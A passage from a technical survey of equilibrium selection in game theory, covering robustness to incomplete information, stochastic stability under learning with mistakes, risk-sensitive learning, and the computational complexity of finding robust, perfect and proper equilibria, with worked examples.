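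None of these equilibria survives. Morris and Ui construct a nearby game, much like the email game, in which chance draws a number and the state depends on whether it is odd or even. One player learns only which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, and so on contains the number. The other learns only which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, and so on contains it. Neither player alone learns much about the state, but their combined information reveals it exactly. A rare type at zero starts a chain of best replies, and in the only equilibrium the players almost always choose the same action in the state that rewards matching and different actions in the other. Each gets nearly 1 instead of 1/2, and no pair of independent strategies in the original game can give both players nearly 1.

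Morris and Ui therefore look for a correlated equilibrium instead. They allow a mediator who knows the state to coordinate the players' actions, provided that players learn nothing new about the state or each other's types from their recommendations. If the game has a potential function, the set of such equilibria that maximise the function's expected value survives, meaning that every nearby game has an equilibrium of this kind close to one in the set.

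In a supermodular game with a potential function, no mediator is needed. If just one ordinary equilibrium maximises the expected potential, it survives by itself. Morris and Ui apply this result to a version of a two-player global game in which neither action is ever dominant. The players always choose the risk-dominant action, as they would in the original version.

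## Which equilibrium does learning with occasional mistakes settle on?

Players in a global game use long chains of reasoning about each other's observations. People can also reach an equilibrium with much less thought, by responding to what others have done recently. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, 1993) and Young (*The Evolution of Conventions*, 1993) studied groups of such players who occasionally make mistakes. They found that, over a very long time, the mistakes can determine which equilibrium the group plays.

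### Best replies with a few mistakes

In the model of Mailath and colleagues, the members of one population repeatedly play a symmetric game with each other, and the more successful actions become more common. In Young's model, different people play each time, and each chooses a best reply to an incomplete record of past play.

Without mistakes, a population that gets close enough to a strict equilibrium moves to it and stays there, so the outcome depends on where the population started. If each choice is a mistake with small probability ε, enough mistakes can move the population from any state to any other, so it never stays in one state forever. In the long run, it spends a fixed share of its time in each state, wherever it started.

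A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the process spends in it does not vanish as ε shrinks to zero. At least one such state always exists, because the shares add up to one and the number of states is finite. A stochastically stable state need not be an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, best replies keep the players moving in a cycle. Two equilibria can also both be stochastically stable.

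### Counting the mistakes

When mistakes are rare, where the population settles depends mostly on how many mistakes it takes to move it. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...* (Ellison, 2000) introduced two ways to count them. The radius of an equilibrium is the smallest number of mistakes after which best replies alone may no longer lead back to it. The coradius is the number of mistakes needed to reach the equilibrium's surroundings from the worst possible starting point. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the equilibrium is harder to leave than to reach, so it is the only stochastically stable state.

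In the two-by-two example, suppose that one population plays as Row and an equally large one plays as Column, and that one randomly chosen player revises at a time. At (Up, Left), Column players prefer Left as long as at least two thirds of the Row players choose Up. If a third of the Row players err, Column players start switching to Right, and Row players then switch to Down. Play can also leave (Up, Left) if five sixths of the Column players err, but that takes more mistakes.

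| Equilibrium | Row players who must err | Column players who must err | Radius, as a share of one population |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Up, Left) | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| (Down, Right) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Either route is enough, so the radius is the smaller number. With only two equilibria, the coradius of one is the radius of the other. Learning therefore selects (Up, Left), because its radius of 1/3 is larger than its coradius of 1/6.

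The same comparison selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in every two-by-two game with two strict equilibria. An equilibrium's radius, as a share of one population, is one minus the larger of the two players' p-dominance thresholds. This share is also the rate of mistakes the equilibrium can survive when two players meet only once, and it is always higher at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

This argument only works if the two populations are the same size, because the radius depends on the number of mistakes, not the share of players who make them. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026) give a formula for unequal populations in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*. With 100 Row players and 300 Column players, it takes 34 Row mistakes to leave (Up, Left) and 50 Column mistakes to leave (Down, Right), so learning selects (Down, Right). With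 the same payoffs, it selects (Down, Right) whenever there are more than twice as many Column players as Row players.

### A game with three actions

*The Evolution of Conventions* notes that stochastic stability and risk dominance can differ in larger games, even with a single population. One example is the three-action game of Barthel and colleagues with one number changed, so that B yields 5 instead of 7 against C. Each number is the payoff to a player who chooses the row's action when the other player chooses the column's.

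| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **C** | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Everyone choosing C looks like the strongest candidate. It has the highest payoff and the largest margin, at 1.5 compared with 1 for B and 0.5 for A. C also beats each of the other actions in a pairwise 50 per cent test, by 6.5 to 6 against B and 4 to 3 against A.

But learning selects B. If 3/8 of a population at C switch to A by mistake, B becomes the best reply, because B yields 5 against A and C yields 0. Leaving B takes more mistakes, since 2/5 of the population must switch to C. Leaving A takes mistakes by only 1/8 of the population, which then moves to B. The radius of B, 2/5, therefore exceeds its coradius, 3/8. The pairwise test between B and C doesn't account for this because it leaves out A, and mistaken switches to A are what move the population from C to B.

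We can still use Young's method when no equilibrium has a radius larger than its coradius. For each equilibrium, we find the set of routes leading to it from all the others that has the lowest total resistance. We then select the equilibrium with the smallest total. Here the total is 1/8 + 3/8 = 0.5 for B and 1/8 + 2/5 = 0.525 for C.

Ellison's paper shows that such surprises cannot happen if a game has an equilibrium that is p-dominant at one half, because learning then selects that equilibrium. For example, if the threshold is below one half in a single large population, more than half the players must err to leave the equilibrium, while fewer than half must err to reach it. The thresholds in the three-action game, 3/5 for B and 5/8 for C, are too high for this result to apply.

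*Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) describes another condition, which Kandori and Rob found in 1998. An action that beats every other action pairwise is stochastically stable if, for any two actions X and Y, X's advantage over Y is greatest when the opponent plays X. The three-action game violates this condition, because B's advantage over C is 2 when the opponent plays B but 5 when the opponent plays A.

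### When costly mistakes are rarer

So far, a mistake that lowers a player's payoff by 8 has been as likely as one that lowers it by 1. Under logit choice, a common alternative, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/η), where η measures the noise. When η is small, a mistake that lowers the payoff by d has a probability of roughly exp(−d/η). Multiplying the probabilities of several mistakes adds their losses in the exponent, so the difficulty of escaping an equilibrium depends on the smallest total loss along any path out of it.

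The player who makes the first mistake on such a path loses at least the smallest deviation loss, which is twice the equilibrium's margin. The margin therefore measures how hard it is to take the first step away from the equilibrium, but a first step with a small loss may not lead to another equilibrium.

In the three-by-three example, suppose that two players take turns at random to revise their actions. At (a, a), the second player loses only 0.5 by switching to c. But the first player's best reply to c is still a, and switching to b would lose 9.5. The players therefore lose 10 in total by moving from (a, a) to (b, b) this way, the same as by switching directly to b. Leaving (b, b) takes a loss of 8, because one player has to switch to a, after which the other's best reply is also a. So (a, a) is stochastically stable, although its margin is a sixteenth of that of (b, b).

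In a game with a potential function φ, players who learn this way spend a share of time in each cell proportional to exp(φ/η). With η = 1, the players in the example would spend 57 per cent of their time at (a, a), 35 per cent at (a, c) and 8 per cent at (b, b). As η shrinks towards zero, the share of (a, a) approaches 100 per cent. *Stochastic stability in spatial games* applies the same principle to players on a lattice who interact only with their neighbours, and there the arrangement with the highest potential is stochastically stable.

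The two-by-two example has no exact potential, so we have to add up the losses from mistakes. Play can leave (Up, Left) if five sixths of the Column players switch by mistake. Each loses 1, so the total loss is 5/6 per member of the population. It can also leave if only a third of the Row players switch, but each of them loses 10, which brings the total to 10/3. Leaving (Down, Right) takes a sixth of the Column players losing 2 each, a total of only 1/3, so (Up, Left) is again the harder equilibrium to leave.

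The resistances to escape, 5/6 and 1/3, have the same ratio as the products of the deviation losses, 10 and 4. This is true in general. Let the losses be r and c at one equilibrium and r′ and c′ at the other. With equal populations, the easiest way out of the first equilibrium has resistance rc divided by the larger of r + r′ and c + c′, and the easiest way out of the second has resistance r′c′ divided by the same number. One loss in each product is the resistance of each mistake, and the other helps determine how many mistakes the escape takes. Unequal populations change both resistances by the same factor, so learning with logit choice settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium whatever the population sizes.

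Logit choice also reverses the result in the three-action game. Mistakes from C to A upset C most easily, but each loses 8 in payoff at first, so they hardly ever happen. The way out of C with the smallest total loss is now through mistakes towards B. Each loses 3 at first, and the loss falls steadily to zero by the time 3/5 of the population have switched, for a total of 0.9 per member. When the population leaves B, each mistake loses 2 at first and nothing by the time 2/5 have switched, for a total of 0.4. Because this total is smaller than the one for leaving C, learning selects C.

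Logit choice agrees with the pairwise test here partly by luck. *Positive feedback in coordination games* shows that with more than two actions, logit choice need not select the equilibrium that wins every pairwise comparison, and Miękisz gives a three-action game on a lattice in which it does not.

### Can the right mistakes select anything?

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that the equilibrium learning settles on depends heavily on assumptions about the mistakes. In their example, each of two players gets 8 if both choose action 1 and 6 if both choose action 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose action 1 gets 0 and the other gets 4. In a large population, it takes mistakes by 40 per cent of the players to move the population away from action 1 and by 60 per cent to move it away from action 2, so learning with uniform mistakes settles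 on action 2.

But many economists interpret these mistakes as experiments, and people have little reason to experiment when everyone plays action 1 and gets 8, the highest payoff in the game. Suppose that players err with probability ε when action 2 is the best reply, and with the smaller probability ε^α when action 1 is. In a population of N, the probability of leaving action 1 is then roughly ε^(0.4αN), and the probability of leaving action 2 is roughly ε^(0.6N). If α is above 3/2, leaving action 1 is less likely, so learning settles on action 1 instead of action 2.

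Bergin and Lipman proved that any long-run behaviour of a population without mistakes can be closely approximated by adding small mistake rates that vary from state to state. With suitable rates, learning can therefore select any strict equilibrium. To change the selection, the rates must shrink at different speeds. If mistakes in one state are always three times as common as in another, the selection stays the same.

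They concluded that a prediction needs a theory of why people make mistakes. Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, proposed one in which avoiding mistakes takes effort, so players try harder when a mistake would lower their payoff more. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger deviation loss, so players make fewer mistakes there. This makes that equilibrium even harder to leave.

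In one of van Damme and Weibull's examples, the effort of keeping the mistake probability at ε costs δ(ε − ln ε). If a mistake loses l on average, the best choice is ε = δ/(l + δ). As δ shrinks to zero, mistakes that lose 4 approach being 1.5 times as common as mistakes that lose 6. A constant ratio doesn't change which equilibrium is selected, so the results from 1993 still hold. Van Damme and Weibull extended this to Young's model for finite games, under conditions on the cost of effort which ensure that all mistake rates shrink at the same speed. Without those conditions, there may be more than one stochastically stable equilibrium, although the risk-dominant one is still among them in their example of this case.

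This reply depends on what players pay attention to. Kolstad argues in *Evolution with endogenous mutations* that the result comes from players choosing their mistake rates according to payoff losses, not from the cost of effort. Bergin and Lipman's experimenters respond to their current payoffs, not to what they would lose by switching. Logit players do respond to losses, but their mistake rates shrink at different speeds, which is why the equilibrium selected in the three-action game could change.

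Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi gave a different reply in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*. They showed that if players interact only with their neighbours and the population is large enough, learning settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium whatever the pattern of mistake rates.

To see why, suppose that N players form a ring and each plays Bergin and Lipman's game with their two neighbours. Action 2 is a best reply if at least one neighbour chooses it, so two adjacent players who switch to it by mistake can convert the whole ring. Moving the ring from action 2 to action 1 takes mistakes by at least half the players, because any two adjacent players who still choose action 2 can bring everyone else back to it. Even if players make mistakes with probability ε³ at action 1 and ε at action 2, two mistakes at action 1 are more likely than N/2 at action 2 when N is greater than twelve and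 ε is small enough.

### How long is the long run?

Stochastic stability describes where a population spends its time after it has switched between equilibria many times, which can take far longer than any population exists. Suppose the two-by-two example has 20 players in each role, who each err 1 per cent of the time and correct their mistakes at once. Leaving (Down, Right) takes four Column mistakes in one period, which happens about once in 23,000 periods. Leaving (Up, Left) takes seven Row mistakes in one period, which happens about once in 1.4 billion periods.

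With 200 players in each role, leaving (Down, Right) takes 34 mistakes and a wait of about 10³⁰ periods. A population that starts there will in practice stay there, even though (Up, Left) is the stochastically stable equilibrium. *Evolutionary games on graphs* likewise concludes that huge waiting times limit the practical relevance of stochastic stability when the population is large or the noise is low.

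Some populations switch much faster. In the ring, two mistakes are enough, regardless of the number of players. Ellison also found that evolution is faster when it can pass through intermediate equilibria. If a switch takes ten mistakes at once, the wait is on the order of 1/ε¹⁰. If the population can instead stop halfway after five mistakes, and needs five more to move on in either direction, the wait is on the order of 1/ε⁵. With ε at 1 per cent, that cuts the wait from about 10²⁰ periods to about 10¹⁰. Ellison's modified coradius accounts for these stops by subtracting a correction for the intermediate equilibria.

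Learning can also get stuck in intermediate equilibria. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) studies people who adopt a product once a large enough share of their neighbours have. Universal adoption remains stochastically stable under conditions where a few early adopters could no longer set off a cascade. But simple best replies, and learning rules with a long memory, can settle on one of a huge number of equilibria with little adoption, and this number grows exponentially with the size of the network.

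### Players who like or dislike risk

In all these models, players compare average payoffs. Mohammadi and colleagues study players who also care about risk. A player who faces an uncertain payoff R values it at

(1/β) · ln E[exp(βR)],

where E is the average. A positive β gives more weight to high payoffs and describes a player who seeks risk. A negative β gives more weight to low payoffs and describes one who avoids it. At β = 0 the formula becomes the ordinary average.

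Consider a symmetric game in which each player gets 4 if both choose action 1, and each gets 3 if both choose action 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose action 1 gets 0 and the other gets 2. With ordinary averages, learning with uniform mistakes selects action 2, which also has the better worst case. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that in games like this with large populations, learning selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium when β is above a single cutoff, and the equilibrium with the better worst case when β is below it. In this game the cutoff is about 0.28. Logit choice leads to the same pattern, though the cutoff can differ.

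If one equilibrium has both the higher payoffs and the better worst case, learning selects it at every β, under either kind of mistake. This also holds for two large populations with different attitudes to risk.

Neither equilibrium of the two-by-two example has this advantage, so attitudes to risk can change which one is selected. The table uses their formula for uniform mistakes, with two populations of equal size and the same β.

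| β | Share who must err to leave (Up, Left) | Share who must err to leave (Down, Right) | Selected equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 42% | 46% | (Down, Right) |
| −0.5 | 38.4% | 38.9% | (Down, Right) |
| 0 | 33% | 17% | (Up, Left) |
| 1 | 21% | 0.03% | (Up, Left) |

The selected equilibrium changes at a β of about −0.47. Learning normally settles on (Up, Left) because Row's payoff of 10 makes Up attractive even when few Column players choose Left. But at β = −1, Row values an even chance of 10 or nothing at only 0.69, hardly more than the 0.57 for an even chance of 2 or nothing.

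These players act as if they revalue every payoff and then compare averages. With equal populations and uniform mistakes, they therefore end up at whichever equilibrium is risk-dominant under the new values. Similarly, valuing money by its square root changed the hunters' risk-dominant choice from stag to hare.

Mohammadi and colleagues give sufficient conditions for an action to be selected in games with more than two actions. Learning in a single large population selects an action if its payoff against itself exceeds every payoff of the other actions by at least D and β is above (ln 2)/D. When players are very averse to risk, a similar result holds for an action whose worst payoff is higher than any payoff the other actions can get against it. For two populations with logit choice, the general case with attitudes to risk is still open.

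The paper also simulates a game between two populations of 100 players in which each population prefers a different equilibrium. As the first population became more risk-seeking, more runs ended near its preferred equilibrium. However, each run lasted only 1,500 revisions, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of a mistake at each revision, so more than nine runs in ten would have contained no mistakes. Since every run started with both populations evenly divided, the simulation mostly shows where best replies lead from that starting point rather than where a population ends up after many mistakes.

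## How hard is it to find the most robust equilibrium?

A large population may never have time to reach the equilibrium that learning selects, but someone who knows the payoffs can look for a robust equilibrium directly. With a full payoff table, they can quickly find the equilibrium with the largest margin. However, the table for a game with many players is too large to write down, and when a game has a shorter description, the search can take too long to be practical.

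### Games with a full payoff table

The margin is half the smallest deviation loss, so we need to know what each player would lose by leaving each cell. A line of the table lists one player's payoffs from each of their own actions, with the other players' actions held fixed. In a two-player game, Row's lines run down the columns and Column's lines run across the rows.

1. On each line, find the best and the second-best payoff.
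2. Give the cell with the best payoff a score equal to the best minus the second-best. Give every other cell on the line its own payoff minus the best.
3. In each cell, take the lowest score of any player. If it is negative, that player would gain by switching, so the cell is not an equilibrium. Otherwise the cell is an equilibrium, and its margin is half this score.
4. Choose the equilibrium with the largest margin.

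Here is a small game to try it on:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 5 | 1, 3 | 2, 0 |
| **Middle** | 2, 1 | 4, 4 | 3, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 7, 2 |

If Column plays Left, Row's payoffs are 6, 2 and 3, so Row's scores are 3, −4 and −3. Doing the same for every line gives these scores:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | −3, −2 | −5, −5 |
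| **Middle** | −4, −3 | 3, 3 | −4, −3 |
| **Bottom** | −3, −2 | −4, −1 | 4, 1 |

Three cells have no negative score, so the game has three pure equilibria. The margin is 1 at (Top, Left), 1.5 at (Middle, Centre) and 0.5 at (Bottom, Right), so (Middle, Centre) is maximally robust.

The method uses each payoff only twice, so its running time is proportional to the size of the table. It also needs very little memory. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, showed that a computer can list all the pure equilibria of such a table while storing little more than its current position in the table. Computing the margins also takes little memory, because the computer can recalculate any score when needed.

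The thresholds for p-dominance take a little longer to compute, because they depend on what a player could gain when the others do not play their equilibrium actions. For every ordered pair of a player's actions, we go through the table and record the most the player could gain by switching from the first to the second. With k actions per player, this takes about k times as long as finding the margins. At (Middle, Centre), the thresholds are 4/7 for Row and 2/5 for Column, which add up to 34/35. This is just under one, so this equilibrium is also robust to incomplete information. At the other two equilibria, the sums are about 1.23 and 1.25.

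### Games too large for a table

A game with 50 players and two actions each has 2⁵⁰ combinations of actions, about a million billion, and a full table needs 50 payoffs for each one. If the players form a network and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of three neighbours, 16 payoffs per player are enough, or 800 in all. Computer scientists call this a graphical game.

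Finding an equilibrium of this game is the hard part. Once we have one, we can quickly compute its margin by comparing two payoffs for each player.

An equilibrium has a margin of at least t exactly when every player has a deviation loss of at least 2t. This adds one condition per player, involving only that player and their neighbours. Gottlob and colleagues wrote the conditions for t = 0 as lists. Each player's list contains every combination of their own and their neighbours' actions at which the player could not gain by switching. For a larger t, we remove from these lists the combinations at which the player would lose less than 2t by switching.

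We can now find the largest margin by repeatedly asking whether there is an equilibrium with a margin of at least t. The largest margin must be half the gap between the best and second-best payoff on some player's line. Each of the 50 players has eight lines, so there are at most 400 candidates, and nine questions are enough if we halve the candidates each time. To find the equilibrium itself, we fix the players' actions one at a time and check whether an equilibrium with the largest margin still exists, which takes at most 50 more questions.

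The difficulty of finding the most robust equilibrium therefore depends on how hard one question is. At t = 0, the question is whether the game has a pure equilibrium. Gottlob and colleagues proved that this is NP-complete, even if no player has more than three neighbours or more than three actions. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of a yes answer in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. NP-complete questions are the hardest in this class, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for answering any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every question in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

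Their proof turns a logical formula into a game. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x or not y", and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. Each variable and each clause becomes a player, and each clause's neighbours are the variables in it. Everyone chooses true, false or undecided. If the variables' choices make every clause true, and the clause players all choose true, nobody can gain by switching. If some clause is false, the players go round in circles:

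1. The clause player prefers to be undecided.
2. The clause's variables then prefer to be undecided too.
3. Once they are, the clause player prefers false.
4. The variables then prefer to go back to true or false.

The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when the formula has a solution. But a variable player always gets the same payoff from true as from false, so every equilibrium in this construction has a margin of zero. The proof shows that finding any pure equilibrium can be hard, but not that finding a robust one is hard when other equilibria are easy to find.

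### Networks with few loops

If the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops, we can find the maximally robust equilibrium by working inwards from the ends. For example, suppose A and C are each linked only to B, and each player chooses 0 or 1. A gets 1 if A and B both choose 0, and 3 if they both choose 1. C gets 3 if C and B both choose 0, and 2 if they both choose 1. B gets 2 for each neighbour who makes the same choice as B, and nobody gets anything for a mismatch.

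If B plays 0, A and C must also play 0 in equilibrium, and they would lose 1 and 3 respectively by deviating. If B plays 1, A and C must also play 1, and they would lose 3 and 2 respectively. B would lose 4 by deviating from either equilibrium. The smallest loss is therefore 1 when everyone plays 0 and 2 when everyone plays 1, so everyone playing 1 is the most robust equilibrium, with a margin of 1.

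In a larger tree, we do this one branch at a time. For each pair of actions by a player and the next player inwards, we record only the largest possible value of the smallest loss in the branch, so we never have to look at combinations of everyone's actions. If each player has only a few neighbours, the running time grows in proportion to the number of players.

Gottlob and colleagues use the same idea to find pure equilibria in networks with some loops. They group the players into overlapping clusters that form a tree, then work through the tree one cluster at a time. This is fast as long as the clusters stay small. We can use the method for any margin t by shortening the lists.

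Deciding whether a game has a pure equilibrium can be NP-complete even when the network is a tree, if one player has a great many neighbours and a formula, rather than a table, describes that player's payoffs. Another construction shows this with a player whose payoffs depend on all the variables, and who plays a version of matching pennies with a second player unless the variables make the formula true.

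### Games that always have a pure equilibrium

In some games, we know that a pure equilibrium exists but not where it is. In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each road depends on how many players use it. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains why such a game always has a pure equilibrium. Suppose that a road has a delay of 1, 2 or 3 minutes when it has one, two or three users. With three users, we give the road a count of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If one driver leaves, the count falls by 3, which is exactly the delay that driver had on the road. The sum of these counts over all the roads, with its sign reversed because drivers want less delay, is a potential function.

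Drivers who keep switching to faster routes must eventually reach a pure equilibrium, but this can take a very long time. Alex Fabrikant and colleagues proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. PLS is the class of problems where the goal is to find a solution with no better neighbour, and where we can quickly find a better neighbour if one exists. PLS-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody knows a fast way to solve them. According to the 2008 survey, finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete even for routes on a road network where delays rise linearly with traffic.

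Following the improvements step by step does not avoid this difficulty. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011) points out that in the hard cases, players starting from almost any state need exponentially many improving moves to reach an equilibrium, whichever moves they choose. The paper gives a fast method for finding states where no player could cut their delay by more than a constant factor. But such a state need not be an equilibrium, so it may not have a margin.

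A maximally robust equilibrium is a pure equilibrium, so finding one is at least as hard as finding a pure equilibrium. How much harder it is depends on the game.

Finding the most robust equilibrium is easy in network coordination games, because everyone choosing the same action is always maximally robust. It is much harder to tell whether there are any other equilibria. In a split equilibrium, both actions are in use and every player has at least as many neighbours who choose the same action as neighbours who choose the other one. Graph theorists call this a satisfactory partition, and *The Satisfactory Partition Problem* (2020) reports that deciding whether a network has one is NP-complete.

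### Players who want to differ from their neighbours

In a network anti-coordination game, each player chooses one of two sides and wants to be on the opposite side from their neighbours. A player's surplus is the number of neighbours on the other side minus the number on their own side. The player would lose twice this surplus by switching, so the margin of an equilibrium is the smallest surplus of any player.

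It is easy to find a pure equilibrium. *Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings* (Kun, Powers and Reyzin, 2013) explains that we can start with any division of the players into two sides and keep moving players who have more neighbours on their own side than on the other. Each move adds at least one link between the two sides, so the process ends after at most as many moves as there are links.

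This equilibrium may have a margin of zero. For a positive margin, every player needs a surplus of at least one. Kun and colleagues proved that deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NP-complete. Finding the maximally robust equilibrium is therefore NP-hard, even though the game always has one, so no fast method works for all games on networks unless every problem in NP has a fast method. Kun and colleagues had already published their result when Arditti and colleagues left the problem of finding maximally robust equilibria open in 2020.

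Settling for an equilibrium that is nearly as robust doesn't make the problem easier. Suppose a fast method always found an equilibrium with at least 1 per cent of the largest possible margin. Whenever the largest margin was positive, the method would find an equilibrium with a positive margin, so it would answer the NP-complete question.

Jain, Stephan and Tang (2026), in *Strictly Unfriendly k-Partitions*, use a simple construction to show where the difficulty comes from. They turn a logical formula into a network in which side 1 stands for true and side 0 for false. The clause "x or y or z" becomes a player whose six neighbours are x, y, z and three players who always choose side 1. If the clause player chose side 1, at least three neighbours would be on the same side, leaving no surplus, so it must choose side 0. It then has a surplus exactly when at least one of x, y and z is true, because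 if all three are false, three neighbours are on each side.

For each variable, one player represents x and another represents "not x". These two players are neighbours, and each one's other neighbours are split equally between the two sides. Neither player can have a surplus unless the two choose opposite sides, so x and "not x" can never both be true.

Jain and colleagues also found that the problem is easy if no player has more than two neighbours. The network then consists of chains and rings, and every player needs all their neighbours on the other side. This is possible unless a ring has an odd number of players or someone has no neighbours. A player with three neighbours can have one on their own side, and allowing such players makes the problem NP-hard.

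The construction for these sparse networks uses at most 13 players for each variable in the formula. Many computer scientists assume that the time needed to solve such formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables (the exponential time hypothesis). If so, the time needed to find a positive margin grows exponentially with the number of players, even when no player has more than three neighbours.

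Some denser networks are still easy to solve. If the players can be divided into two groups so that every link runs between the groups, a quick search will find the division. Its margin is the smallest number of neighbours that any player has, and no equilibrium has a larger margin. Tree-like networks are also easy to solve with the method above. Arditti and colleagues' seven-player example has only 128 combinations of actions, so a computer can try them all.

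Choosing the equilibrium with the highest potential would not be easier. In an anti-coordination game, this means putting as many links as possible between the two sides, which is the NP-hard problem MAX-CUT.

Zhigang Cao and Xiaoguang Yang proved that when some players want to match their neighbours and others want to differ, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard. This makes Arditti and colleagues' condition for a pure equilibrium more useful, because we can quickly check whether the coordinating players form a cohesive group. Kun and colleagues found the same difficulty when links run in only one direction. For example, if three players in a ring each want to differ only from the next, there is no pure equilibrium, because with only two choices, two neighbours must always choose the same one.

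### How hard are the other criteria?

For games with a full payoff table, the margin is easier to work with than most of the alternatives. For example, a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium always exists but can be hard to recognise.

To check whether an equilibrium of a two-player game is trembling-hand perfect, we only have to check that neither player's strategy is weakly dominated. A computer can do this quickly with linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard* (Miltersen, 2008) proves that with three players, checking whether an equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect is NP-hard, even if the equilibrium is pure.

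Miltersen's proof starts with any three-player game and a number r, and gives each player an extra action, Out. The first player gets r if anyone chooses Out, and the original game's payoff otherwise. The other two always get 0. Everyone choosing Out is an equilibrium, and the first player's choice matters only if both of the others choose another action by mistake. If their mistakes could keep the first player below r in the original game, whatever the first player did, then Out is a best reply to those mistakes and the equilibrium is perfect. If the first player could get more than r against any such mistakes, the equilibrium is not perfect. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard.

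This equilibrium has a margin of zero, since the second and third players lose nothing by switching. An equilibrium with a positive margin is strict and therefore perfect, so the hard cases are all weak equilibria.

Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, proved that checking whether a given equilibrium is perfect is still NP-hard when all three players always get the same payoff. But we can easily find a perfect equilibrium in such a game by allowing for small mistakes and choosing the combination of intended actions with the highest average payoff. Finding a perfect equilibrium can therefore be easier than checking a given one.

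In general, finding a perfect equilibrium is about as hard as finding any Nash equilibrium, which may be mixed. With two players, both problems are PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems about fixed points, which a continuous function maps to themselves. *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (2020) contrasts PPAD with PLS, a class of problems about local maxima. Nobody knows a fast method for PPAD-complete problems, but they are probably not NP-hard.

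With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities can be irrational, so a computer can only approximate them. *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (Etessami, Hansen and colleagues, 2014) proved that this approximation problem is FIXP_a-complete. FIXP_a is the class of problems that amount to approximating a fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima. Approximating an ordinary Nash equilibrium is also FIXP_a-complete.

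To approximate a perfect equilibrium by finding an equilibrium of the game with mistakes, the mistake rate must be extremely small. Anagnostides and colleagues constructed three-player games, of a size that grows with n, in which the result can be far from every perfect equilibrium even at a mistake rate of 1/2^(2ⁿ). Etessami and colleagues avoid writing out such a small number by describing it as a short series of instructions to square a fraction repeatedly.

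Proper equilibria are even harder to recognise. Miltersen did not know whether it was easy to check that an equilibrium of a two-player game is proper. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) report in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* that this check is NP-hard. Finding a proper equilibrium is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, and Zhang and colleagues proved that this is also true when players move in turn and the game is a tree of moves. But they found that it is NP-hard in a broader class of games, where linear inequalities describe each player's options.

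| Criterion | Finding an equilibrium | Checking a given one |
|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | Linear time | Linear time |
| Perfect, two players | PPAD-complete | Polynomial time |
| Perfect, three or more players | FIXP_a-complete (approximation) | NP-hard |
| Proper, two players | PPAD-complete | NP-hard |
| Proper, three or more players | FIXP_a-complete (approximation) | NP-hard |

The margin has an advantage in this comparison because it applies only to pure equilibria, and a payoff table has at most one of these per cell.

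In potential games with many players and a short description, the difference is smaller. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that finding a pure perfect or proper equilibrium in these games is PLS-complete, like finding any pure equilibrium. Their method lets players make improving moves but treats the mistake rate ε as a symbol, so a payoff might be 3 − 2ε or 3 − 5ε. It compares payoffs for very small ε by their constants, then, if those are equal, by their coefficients of ε, and so on. In some games, these moves take exponentially longer to reach a perfect equilibrium than ordinary improving moves take to reach a Nash equilibrium, but in others the reverse is true.

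Harsanyi and Selten's procedure is harder still. Carrying it out is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. PSPACE, the class of all such problems, includes everything in NP and probably much more. The procedure requires finding the particular equilibrium at the end of the tracing path, and nobody knows a general shortcut to it.

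Other ways of choosing among mixed equilibria are often hard too. Gottlob and colleagues cite a proof by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium with certain natural properties, such as a total payoff to the players of at least a given amount.

Robustness to incomplete information is easy to confirm when the p-dominance thresholds add up to less than one. In supermodular games with two actions per player, we can also confirm it by finding a monotone potential. The unknowns are the potential's value in each cell and a scale for each player's payoffs, and all the conditions are linear inequalities. Given the full payoff table, linear programming can therefore find a monotone potential or show that none exists in polynomial time. Outside such cases, robustness is harder to check because the definition covers infinitely many nearby games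 and gives no direct way to check them.

### Does stability make the search easier?

If a game's equilibria barely move when its payoffs change, they might be easier to find. Maria-Florina Balcan and Mark Braverman studied this in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games*. They call a two-player game stable if, whenever no payoff changes by more than ε, every equilibrium of the new game is within some small distance of an equilibrium of the original.

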